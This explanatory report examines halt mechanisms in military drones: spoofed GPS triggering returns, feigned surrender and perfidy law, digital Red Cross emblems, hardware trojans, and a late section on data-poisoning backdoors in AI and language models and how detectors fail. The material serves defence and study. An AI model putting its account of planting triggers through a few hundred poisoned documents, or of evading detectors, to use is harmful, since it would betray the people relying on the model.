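| Having too little battery to get home | Shift the position further from home | Calculate the distance from the drone's own sensors |
| Reaching the end of the permitted time | Shift the satellite time | Use a clock that the crew sets before launch |
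| Finding that its navigation sources disagree | Spoof the satellites clumsily | Ignore the satellites and continue on the other sources while their error stays small |

A false position can trigger a drone's low-battery return even when it has enough charge to get home. A drone with enough charge to fly 35 km is safe at 20 km from home, but a false signal that places it 36 km away makes it turn back at once.

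The last row matters because an enemy can use a spoofing detector to halt a drone. If the drone lands whenever it detects spoofing, the enemy only has to send a false signal that the detector catches. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues recommended combining detection with a way to keep flying without GPS.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates which protections to add first. Suppose that under attack the chance of a false halt on one mission is one in a million from the signed order, 5 per cent each from the patrol boundary, the airport list and the home position, 10 per cent each from the lost link and the disagreement rule, 3 per cent from the battery and 1 per cent from the clock. If these risks are independent, the drone stops falsely on 33 per cent of missions, and better cryptography would not noticeably change that. Deleting the airport list and flying on through disagreements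 cuts the figure to 22 per cent. If the other protections reduce the boundary, home and battery risks to 0.5 per cent each, it falls to 12 per cent, mostly from the lost link. One transmitter could trigger several rules at once, which would make the totals lower than those calculated here.

The patrol boundary also has to work when the drone really does leave its area. As with two channels for halt orders, a drone that turns back only when both position sources agree will more often fail to turn back. But it will seldom go on attacking outside its area, because either source alone can stop its attacks. A spoofer can therefore interrupt the attacks by faking one source, so the limits on repeated pauses should apply here too.

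Someone needs to be responsible for the list of conditions that make a drone land or return, because any software update can add to it. An autopilot bought from a civilian supplier may contain height limits, battery rules or restricted zones that the army never asked for, so the army should require the supplier to declare them all.

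## Handling feigned surrender, protected emblems and the law on false orders

Some of the conditions that should stop a weapon come from the law of war, so an army can't lawfully delete them from the software. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. That means people in enemy hands, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British organisation Article 36, adds that attackers must do everything feasible to check the target's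 status beforehand.

A weapon that recognises raised hands or a red cross can comply with some of the rules on surrender and protected emblems without an operator. But an enemy can then stop it by faking either signal. Cryptography cannot authenticate a surrender, because a surrendering soldier has no key to sign the signal.

### Sparrow's argument about surrender

The philosopher Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, assumes that in at least some settings autonomous weapons will be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, and argues that surrender would still be a serious problem there:

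1. Soldiers must not attack an enemy who has clearly signalled surrender.
2. To obey this rule, a weapon has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Finding a human-sized heat source next to a rifle is easier than telling that the person has dropped the rifle, left cover and raised both hands.
3. The signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to identify intentions. Surrendering soldiers intend to stop fighting and submit, intend to show this, and intend to show it so plainly that an enemy who missed it would be negligent.
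4. Some soldiers feign surrender, so the weapon also has to tell real intentions from pretended ones. Otherwise its targets will surrender whenever it approaches and resume fighting when it leaves.
5. In many kinds of fighting, machines will not manage this reliably for years, perhaps decades.
6. The workarounds either leave some surrendering soldiers at risk or sacrifice much of the weapon's military value.

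Sparrow concludes that such weapons can be acceptable on a "tight leash", meaning that they strike soon after launch and the person launching them can check for surrender. Sparrow is undecided about a "long leash", on which a weapon may search for targets for hours or months, but feels it would be wrong.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the standard machines must meet. The roboticist Ronald Arkin would compare them with what soldiers actually do, and soldiers often miss or ignore a surrender. Sparrow also considers two stricter standards, which would require a machine to match a soldier who takes every reasonable care or to be nearly perfect. Suppose that out of 1,000 surrendering people, ordinary soldiers would attack 50 and careful soldiers 10. A machine that attacked 30 would meet Arkin's standard and fail both of the others. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025)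 is closer to Arkin's view and regards autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

The lawyer Michael Schmitt assigns responsibility to whoever launches the weapon, which suggests that a launch is acceptable if the risk to surrendered people is low enough. Torpedoes offer some support for this view. A heavy torpedo may run for 40 minutes, and if its target surrendered in that time, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime. However, somebody looked at that ship before firing, whereas a weapon left to find its own targets may attack people nobody has looked at. If the duty of care is owed to each of those people, a low average risk is a poor justification for the launch. A halt link weakens this objection if an operator is watching and can call the weapon off.

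Another reply, which Sparrow draws from the ethicist Stephen Coleman, is that nobody can surrender to a machine that can't take prisoners, so the weapon would have no surrender to recognise. But article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. It does not mention acceptance. Sparrow adds that if surrender to such weapons were impossible, using them with little human supervision would be wrong, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

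Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a drone on Faylaka Island in 1991, and in May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut followed a Ukrainian drone to captivity after its crew dropped a note with instructions. In both cases people were watching the video. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* separates the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion. A drone alone may be able to recognise the attempt, but soldiers usually have to process and complete the surrender.

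### Sparrow's workarounds

A weapon could request a person's permission before every attack, but only while its communications link works. Alternatively, it could attack only troops who are firing. Sparrow expects that enemy troops would then stop firing whenever the weapon came near, which is lawful and would halt its attack without their having to surrender.

Armies could also carry beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. This is plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not for every infantry soldier or insurgent. Soldiers who had lost their beacon could not surrender unless the weapon also recognised the older signals, which an enemy could still fake.

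Sparrow thinks the most promising approach is to restrict these weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. Aircraft have no agreed way to surrender in flight. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out, and a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. A camera could probably detect these signals, but not whether the crew meant them.

### Recognising surrender by camera

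The perception problem has eased since 2015, because small computers can now find people in live video and estimate the position of their limbs. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose training software on daylight and thermal footage to recognise people who are surrendering, wounded or unarmed. A drone that detected such a person would ask its operator to abort the attack, or abort it without asking. The paper describes a concept and reports no tests. The software would also have to distinguish wounded people from soldiers lying in ambush, who may look much the same from above.

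Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if the enemy fakes surrender often. Suppose a drone meets 1,000 groups of soldiers, of which 20 are truly surrendering. Its software recognises 95 per cent of surrenders and mistakes 2 per cent of the other groups for surrendering ones. It raises about 39 alerts, about half of them genuine. If 200 of the fighting groups fake surrender convincingly, the software flags them at the same 95 per cent rate as real surrenders. It then raises about 225 alerts, of which 8 per cent are genuine.

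An enemy can also make images that software misclassifies but people recognise correctly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in every laboratory image and in about 85 per cent of the frames filmed from a moving car. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a standard classifier labelled a rifle from most angles (*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 2018). Both teams knew the internal workings of the classifier they attacked, as an enemy might after capturing a drone.

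These models were older and simpler than those a new weapon would carry, so the success rates don't apply to it. The method could still make a model classify an ammunition truck as an ambulance without any marking a passer-by would notice. Checking the truck from several angles and with a thermal camera makes the deception harder. Hidden triggers planted in the model during training are a separate problem.

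### The Red Cross digital emblem

Computers can authenticate an emblem that carries a digital signature. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem for the servers, networks and data of medical services and of Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations. Like a painted red cross, it signals a protection that the law already gives. ICRC advisers D’Cunha and Vignati stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool.

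The ICRC's chosen design is called ADEM, for Authentic Digital Emblem. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes how it works:

1. A hospital signs a statement that lists its protected internet addresses and the dates between which the statement is valid.
2. An authority, such as a government or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement of the hospital's public key. It can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and for how long.
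3. Each organisation ties its main keys to its web address through certificates in public logs, so that it can't later deny that a key was its own.
4. Someone planning a cyber operation fetches the emblem, checks the signatures and decides whether to trust the authority behind it.

No central body issues the emblems, so an attacker may accept an endorsement from a neutral state and doubt one from the enemy's government. The enemy's government could endorse a false hospital, but its signature would then be evidence against that government.

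Attackers also need to check for an emblem without the hospital noticing. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Emblems* that an army could otherwise use emblems to detect attackers, who would then stop checking for them. One solution is to publish the emblem in the domain name system, the internet's address book, where a check can be hard to distinguish from ordinary lookups. A hospital must also be able to remove its emblem if it fears that the marking attracts attacks. Someone who copied the emblem before its removal could still present it until it expires. The example in Linker's specification is valid for 31 days.

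The digital emblem is not yet in use, and La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) quotes the ICRC's director-general as saying that no recognised one exists. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva on 9 July 2026, after several national societies had tested it, and expects the next phase to take several years. A technical report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is due in January 2028, according to the agency's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would then have to amend an annex of Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol.

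### Authenticated emblems for hospitals and ambulances

Work on a standard for digital emblems has started with domain names and excludes QR codes and short-range radio tags for now, according to the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. A drone approaching a field hospital would see the tents but not an emblem attached to a domain name.

Hinck and colleagues outline a version for buildings. The hospital transmits a radar signal that the drone uses to calculate the hospital's position. The drone looks up that position in a database of protected sites, sends a radio query to a tag on the building and breaks off the attack if the tag replies. But the drone needs a data link for the lookup, its query can reveal its approach, and jamming the hospital's beacon exposes the hospital to attack.

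An enemy can also record a hospital's signed emblem and replay it beside an ammunition depot, because the signature proves who made the emblem but not where the transmitter is. The drone can reject the copy if the signed emblem includes the hospital's coordinates and nobody has falsified the drone's own position. An ambulance moves, so it would need to sign a new position every few seconds with a key stored on board, and anyone who stole the ambulance would have the key.

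A drone that sends a fresh challenge would be able to detect a replayed recording, but it would also alert the people at the site. A drone that only listens stays hidden but is easier to fool. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) deals with the same conflict on computer networks, where a dishonest administrator may copy an emblem to other machines or watch who checks it.

The emblem also has to fit on the medium that carries it. Hinck and colleagues estimate that an ordinary digital certificate is one to two kilobytes, while a passive radio tag holds about one. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, too large for such a tag. It would fit in the largest standard QR code, which holds 2,953 bytes, but would leave little room for anything else.

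Signed emblems could make real hospitals easier to recognise and so reduce missed halts. They would do much less to prevent false halts. A hospital with only a painted cross, or no marking at all, keeps its legal protection, so an army can't program its drones to ignore every unsigned red cross.

Hinck and colleagues also suggest putting radio tags on all portable weapons and sparing anyone who isn't carrying a tag. An army could defeat this by removing the tags from its own rifles, which would make all its soldiers look protected.

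### Ruses and perfidy in the treaties

The Hague Regulations of 1907 bind all states as customary law, while Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, which include Russia and Ukraine but not the United States.

| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Hague Regulations, article 23(b) | Forbids killing or wounding enemies treacherously |
| Hague Regulations, article 23(f) | Forbids improper use of the flag of truce, the Geneva badges, and the enemy's flag, insignia and uniform |
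| Hague Regulations, article 24 | Permits ruses of war |
| Protocol I, article 37(1) | Forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy |
| Protocol I, article 37(2) | Permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation |
| Protocol I, article 38 | Forbids improper use of the red cross and other emblems of the Conventions, deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and other protective signs, and unauthorised use of the UN emblem |
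| Protocol I, article 39 | Forbids using neutral states' flags, insignia and uniforms in a conflict, and using the enemy's during attacks or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations |

Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as inviting an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Its examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status.

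A ruse may deceive just as thoroughly, but it exploits some other belief. In the Lieber Institute's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan gives an example from the First World War that may not be true. Allied soldiers threw tins of meat into a German trench until the Germans looked forward to them, and then threw a grenade. Khachatryan considers this lawful because the Germans relied on experience, not on any legal protection.

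### A forged stand-down order and a false armistice

A forged order in the name of the enemy's own commander is normally a lawful ruse. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare listed such orders as legitimate, and by that standard Operation Corona's false orders to land would be too. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, an analysis from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, considers a similar case in which one army hacks the other's tracking system and swaps the symbols for the two forces, so pilots suspend an air strike because the target appears to be friendly. This is not perfidy, because the law of war gives soldiers no protection against fire from their own side.

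Lawyers disagree about whether the swapped symbols break article 39. On a narrow reading, the enemy's "emblems" are concrete objects such as flags and uniforms, so codes and passwords may be used. A broader reading includes symbols on a screen. Using a stolen key to send a drone a halt order displays no emblem to anyone, so it is probably lawful on either reading.

Whether a forged stand-down order is perfidy can depend on the reason it gives. "Cease fire and return to base" exploits soldiers' obedience, but "Cease fire, ambulances are crossing" exploits their duty to spare the wounded, and it is perfidy if the sender uses the pause to kill the soldiers who obeyed.

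A false announcement of an armistice also exploits the belief that the law now requires both sides to stop fighting. The same American manual called it treacherous to broadcast that an armistice exists when it does not. Article 37 doesn't mention this trick, but the acts it lists are only examples. The ICRC's study finds that customary law also bans agreeing to a truce in order to attack by surprise.

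Deceiving an enemy with a false armistice is perfidy only if it leads to someone being killed, injured or, on some readings, captured. In November 1805 the French marshals Murat and Lannes told the Austrians guarding a mined bridge at Vienna that an armistice had been signed, and took the bridge without a fight. If they had only captured the defenders, the ICRC would consider that perfidy under today's rules, while the United States holds that the customary ban does not cover capture. An army that used a false armistice only to escape would not commit perfidy on either view, because nobody would have been killed, injured or captured.

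### Whether anyone can betray a machine's confidence

If soldiers raise their hands to an autonomous drone and, once it moves on, shoot the troops it was protecting, it is unclear whether they have betrayed anyone's confidence, as perfidy requires, because a classifier's "confidence" is a number, not trust. CCDCOE reports that experts disagree about a similar case, in which a hacked insulin pump accepts a killer's commands as a doctor's. Some hold that deceiving the computer is enough for perfidy, while others hold that a human must be deceived.

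Khachatryan concludes that it is "almost certainly" a ruse for troops to adopt movements that a weapon's software has learned to treat as harmless. This doesn't settle the case of raised hands, because surrender obliges the other side to hold fire, while those movements have no legal meaning.

The wording of article 37 favours the experts who say a human must be deceived, because it refers to leading an adversary "to believe". But the rule's purpose favours the experts who disagree, since if soldiers may freely fake surrender to machines, armies will have a reason to build machines that ignore surrender, and people who are really surrendering will be killed.

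Either way, article 37 doesn't cover soldiers who feign surrender only to shoot down an uncrewed drone, because they haven't killed, injured or captured anyone. They have broken the separate rules on flags of truce if they waved a white flag, but not if they only raised their hands.

Misuse of the red cross is a simpler case because article 38 bans improper use absolutely. An army that paints the emblem on an ammunition truck breaks the article even if nobody is deceived or hurt. If the army uses the emblem perfidiously and causes death or serious injury, article 85 makes that a grave breach, which states must prosecute.

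A pattern that only software identifies as a red cross is harder to classify. No person would recognise it as the emblem, so a court might decide that the army never used it. The same doubt applies to a red cross that a hacker inserts into the drone's video, since CCDCOE finds it unclear how far the ban covers digital images. Until states settle this, designers should not count on the law to deter either trick.

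### Holding fire when surrender may be false

The earlier formulas for doubtful orders don't apply once a surrender is clear, because the law does not let an army weigh a surrendered person's life against military advantage. Designers can still limit what a fake surrender achieves. When a drone recognises a surrender, it should remove only the people concerned from its target list and remain able to attack others. People who fake a surrender are then safe for as long as they stay harmless, but they can't stop the fleet.

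When the software detects a possible surrender, the drone can **pause and refer the case to a person**. This also narrows the legal gap, because anyone who fakes surrender is then deceiving a human being. However, the pause may give fakers time to reach cover or open fire, and the referrals take up the operator's attention. In the earlier example, faking increased the operator's alerts almost sixfold, so people who truly surrender are judged by a tired operator who has seen mostly fakes. The software in that example also misses one genuine surrender in 20, and nobody reviews those. If jamming blocks the referral, the drone should continue to spare that group.

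The drone can also hold fire and keep watch, then attack again if someone picks up a weapon. If a drone can spend 20 minutes over the site per flight and infantry need two hours to arrive, guarding one group takes six flights, so an enemy can tie up a drone unit by having a few soldiers raise their hands. People who are truly surrendering have to wait in the open for those two hours, possibly under fire from their own side, and a sudden movement may look like a hostile act. The drone's operators can give them instructions by loudspeaker or dropped note.

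Sparrow notes that people who surrender to a drone may be entitled to fight again after a reasonable time if nobody can collect them, and fears that armies will then treat every surrender to a drone as a trick. A commander who can't send anyone should record that the drone left them behind, so that a later patrol doesn't take their return to the fighting as proof that they faked the surrender.

Finally, the drone can **record the abuse**, signing the video with its own key and adding the time and place. Investigators can use the recording against soldiers who faked surrender, or against an operator who attacked people who were sincerely surrendering. Recording won't deter fakers if they can destroy the drone before it transmits, so it should send short clips to another drone as it films, though this may reveal its position. The footage could also endanger people who truly surrender, because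 their own government may see it and punish them or their families. The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners from public curiosity, so the army should keep the recordings for investigators and not publish them.

The software should not be changed to ignore raised hands because a feigned surrender has been recorded. The next group may be sincere, and its right to surrender does not depend on what other soldiers did. Commanders can instead keep their own troops further away and under cover until the people surrendering have moved clear of their weapons. This takes longer but doesn't require the drone to infer anyone's intentions.

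## Keeping backdoors out of chips, supply chains and AI models

Armies almost never make the chips that their drones use to check the signatures on halt orders. An enemy who altered such a chip before delivery could make it accept a forged order or reject every genuine one, however strong the cryptography is.

Engineers call such a malicious change to a circuit a hardware trojan. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the effect it then has. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) distinguishes triggers that need several signals at once from triggers that need a series of events over time. *TroPUF* (2026) also describes triggers that count how often the chip has been used.

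*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts a trojan's effects into four kinds: changing what the circuit does, leaking information, degrading performance and shutting something down. Any of them can defeat a halt mechanism. For example, a trojan that leaks a shared key lets the enemy forge orders, and one that shuts down the radio receiver has the same effect as jamming.

### Where a trojan can get in

| Stage | How an attacker can add a trojan |
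|---|---|
| Design | Hide it in a circuit block that the designer buys in, or bribe an engineer to add it |
| Manufacture | Alter the chip's layout at the factory, or foundry, that makes it |
| Assembly | Solder an altered chip, or one extra part, onto the circuit board |
| Delivery | Intercept the finished equipment, change it and send it on |
| Maintenance | Supply an altered spare part or software update |

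Most companies that design chips pay an outside foundry to make them, as *Quantum Trojan Insertion* (2025) points out, so the foundry sees the whole layout and can add to it. Attackers can also tamper with parts later in the supply chain. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit parts in the defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. The counterfeiters wanted money, but a saboteur could use the same route. A leaked document from 2010 describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit, installed implants and sent it on to the buyer.

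### What attackers have done, and what people only allege

In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a working trojan, called A2, into a real chip. A foundry could add it without the designer's knowledge. It contains a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs seldom switch that wire, so the charge leaks away. The attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills and changes one stored bit, which gives the program full control of the processor. The addition is about the size of one logic gate, and because it is analog, the usual digital tests do not model it.

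The best-known report of a backdoor in a military-grade chip is less clear. In 2012, Skorobogatov and Woods's *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* described a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a chip whose buyers program its circuits themselves. The backdoor was among the functions of the chip's test port, in the silicon, not in software. The researchers also extracted the key that opened it. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a statement in which they blamed the manufacturer.

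The maker, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass a user's security. It said it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped, and that entering test mode on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode. Slashdot's *Backdoor Found In China-Made US Military Chip* noted at the time that nobody else seemed to have confirmed the finding and that Skorobogatov was trying to sell the scanning technology. The hidden access may well have been real, but a leftover factory test function would look much the same as sabotage. Nobody has shown that China, where the researchers say the chip was made, was involved.

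Israel carried out a large supply-chain attack without a trojan in a chip. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded after receiving a message, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about 3,000. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged Israel's responsibility. Israeli agents had sold the pagers through front companies, with explosive hidden in the batteries. Hezbollah reportedly put some through airport-style scanners without finding it. The pagers worked normally for months until one signal set them all off, which is how a trojan in a drone fleet would behave.

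In February 2025 Russian state media reported a smaller attack of this kind, in which donated goggles exploded when drone crews switched them on. The account comes only from the Russian side.

The best-documented recent backdoor was in XZ Utils, compression software that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan added it after spending about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. The engineer Andres Freund found it in March 2024 because logins were taking half a second longer than they should have.

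Evidence about power equipment is weaker. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* cited two unnamed people who said American experts had found undeclared communication devices in some inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. One said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undeclared devices, including cellular radios. Reuters could not establish how many machines the experts had examined, and Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". DW reports no known case of Chinese inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid, but quotes an estimate that control of about 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption. The published evidence doesn't show whether the reported devices were meant for sabotage or maintenance.

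The case closest to a halt mechanism is only an allegation. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, and Syrian air defences did not stop them. The following year, IEEE Spectrum reported speculation that a hidden kill switch in commercial chips had turned off the Syrian radar. Nobody has produced such a chip, and jamming or an intrusion into the air-defence network would explain the defences' failure equally well.

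No published case shows an enemy using a hidden trigger in a chip to stop a weapon, but published cases do show that engineers can build such a chip and that an intelligence service can get altered equipment into an opponent's hands. Designers should treat doing both as feasible for a capable state, though there is no basis for estimating how often it happens.

### Why testing rarely finds a trigger

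A tester who doesn't know a hardware Trojan's trigger can only find it by chance. In an example from *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), the trigger is one of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of n input bits. For 64 bits, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. At a billion tries a second, trying them all would take 585 years, and a year of random testing would have about a 0.17 per cent chance of finding the trigger.

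The same rarity keeps the trojan from going off by accident. A receiver that takes in a million random 64-bit values every second for 20 years has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of receiving the trigger value.

A trigger that needs three such values in the right order is far harder still to find. Triggers that count are also hard to find because they can take longer to fire than a test lasts. A 48-bit counter that advances a billion times a second fills up after a little over three days of continuous running, so a chip could pass a two-day test and fail on the fourth day of a war.

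Testers can instead search the design for circuits that are rarely active. However, *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) notes that modern designs have millions of nodes. Many legitimate circuits are also rarely active, including the halt circuit. A search will flag the halt circuit on every weapon, so a trojan hidden inside it will not stand out.

### How poisoned data plants a trigger in a model

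An attacker can also put a backdoor into a trained AI model without touching a chip or a line of code. Suppose an army trains a model to recognise vehicles, and an attacker secretly adds training pictures of tanks with a small painted mark, each picture labelled "ambulance". Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels, so the model learns to link the mark with ambulances. It still recognises unmarked tanks, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Stickers can fool a classifier trained on untampered data too, but with a backdoor the attacker creates the weakness and can choose its form in advance.

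The trigger can also make a model useless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A trigger phrase was meant to make them produce gibberish. In a model that plans missions or passes on orders, this would amount to a false halt. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

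For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The experiment suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents, and a larger collection offers more places to hide them. Many people had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on smaller models that issue computer commands, poisoning at most 0.1 per cent of the initial training text and keeping all later training clean. At the 0.1 per cent rate, after all training, the trigger made the model run the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 13 per cent of test requests for the smallest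 model, 52 per cent for the middle one and 93 per cent for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. The last figure implies an average success rate of at least about 8 per cent per try. That would be poor for an attacker who needs every drone in a fleet to stop at once, but enough for one who can repeat the trigger.

The poisoned models also passed ordinary tests. The largest scored 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one.

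Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor the researchers planted during fine-tuning. The same type of training barely changed the backdoors Hu and colleagues planted earlier, so an army should not count on it to clean a model of unknown origin.

These results come from language models, and a drone's target recogniser is a different kind of model. An army can collect its own training pictures and control who labels them, but if it starts from a public model to save time and money, it also takes on any backdoor that model already contains.

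### How well detection works now

The fullest official assessment comes from TrojAI, a research programme that US intelligence agencies began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to detect a backdoor in a finished model. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights, which is fast but becomes much less effective on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which takes more computation but did better in the programme's contests.

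Both can raise false alarms, because honestly trained models also learn accidental shortcuts. A model trained only on images of cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut much as it would a planted trigger.

The detectors were also tuned to triggers that nearly always work. In one round on language models, the four best detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their worst result was about the same as chance. An attacker who can repeat the trigger may therefore prefer a less reliable one. Reese and colleagues also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it is gone.

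Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a newer scanner, which works because poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It gets the model to reproduce some of this text and searches it for likely triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only query a vendor's model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images, the kind most drones would carry.

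*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that another method ranked strings resembling the real trigger first in a widely used test model, although none of them activated the backdoor. Such strings would still help an inspector narrow the search for the trigger.

Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal signals from two small language models to distinguish prompts containing a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. The researchers already knew the triggers, an advantage an army would not have. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors that scored above 99 per cent on a standard measure in controlled tests, and some of them were built without examples of the trigger.

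Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that whoever trains certain networks can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even with access to every weight. The backdoor lets its owner alter an input heavily while barely changing the output. The proof applies only to networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and it has other restrictions. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that a similar backdoor is possible in ordinary modern networks, but the argument depends on an unproved conjecture.

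Attackers are more limited when they can only slip wrongly labelled examples into someone else's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule in that case. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and will seldom have those before the first attack. Even so, the two proofs suggest that an army should worry more about who trains its model than about who supplies some of the data. If the army can afford it, it should train the model itself.

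### Defences against trojans, with their costs and gaps

A **trusted foundry** is a chip factory that the government has vetted. In 2024 the United States awarded Intel up to $3 billion to build secure production of advanced chips for defence. Vetting makes it harder to alter a chip during manufacture, but it doesn't remove a trojan already in the design or stop someone from adding one during repairs. It also cannot rule out a disloyal employee.

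**Inspection** compares a finished chip with its design. In 2023 researchers in Bochum, Germany, prepared design files that differed from four chips in 40 places, then photographed the chips with an electron microscope to look for the differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all in the most advanced chip. They also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit cells. The method destroys the chip, so an army can check only a sample, and it can't find a trojan that is also in the design file. For boards and boxes, taking the equipment apart can be enough. American experts found the undeclared inverter radios this way, according to Security Affairs' *Experts found rogue devices, including hidden cellular radios, in Chinese-made power inverters*.

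This result suggests that designers can cheaply protect the halt function by putting it on a separate, older type of chip that inspectors can check completely. Checking a signature and cutting the power to a fuse don't need an advanced chip. The AI processor can then be as modern as the mission requires, provided that it can't override the halt chip.

**Split manufacture** has one foundry make the transistors and a second, trusted one add the upper layers of wiring, so the first doesn't know exactly what the circuit does. But connected parts usually sit close together, and in 2013 researchers used this to correctly guess about 96 per cent of the missing connections in small test circuits. An attacker may need to guess only one connection correctly. The second foundry also has to align its layers precisely with the first's, which raises the cost and spoils some chips.

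**Restricting suppliers** is simpler to administer. The annual defence bill that the US House passed in July 2026 would bar the Pentagon from buying certain power chips made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The ban would cover only non-commercial chips and is mainly a response to Chinese subsidies. Restricting where chips are made also doesn't reveal who designed them or handled them in transit.

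**Diverse suppliers** limit how much of a fleet one trojan can stop. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of delivering chips with a hidden trigger. If one supplier equips all 1,000 drones in a fleet, there is a 2 per cent chance that the enemy can stop all of them. If four suppliers equip 250 each, the chance that the enemy can stop at least 250 rises to 7.8 per cent, but the chance that it can stop them all falls to about 1 in 6 million. The average number of drones at risk is 20 in both cases. An army that can fight on with 750 drones should prefer four suppliers, even though it must pay for four sets of tests and spare parts. The benefit shrinks if the four suppliers license the same circuit block or use the same foundry.

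Whether using different suppliers helps within one drone depends on the voting rule. With three halt receivers from three such suppliers, the chance that a trojan could cause a false halt is 5.9 per cent if any one receiver can stop the drone, and 0.12 per cent if two must agree. The chip that counts the votes then needs the strictest inspection, because a trojan there defeats all three receivers.

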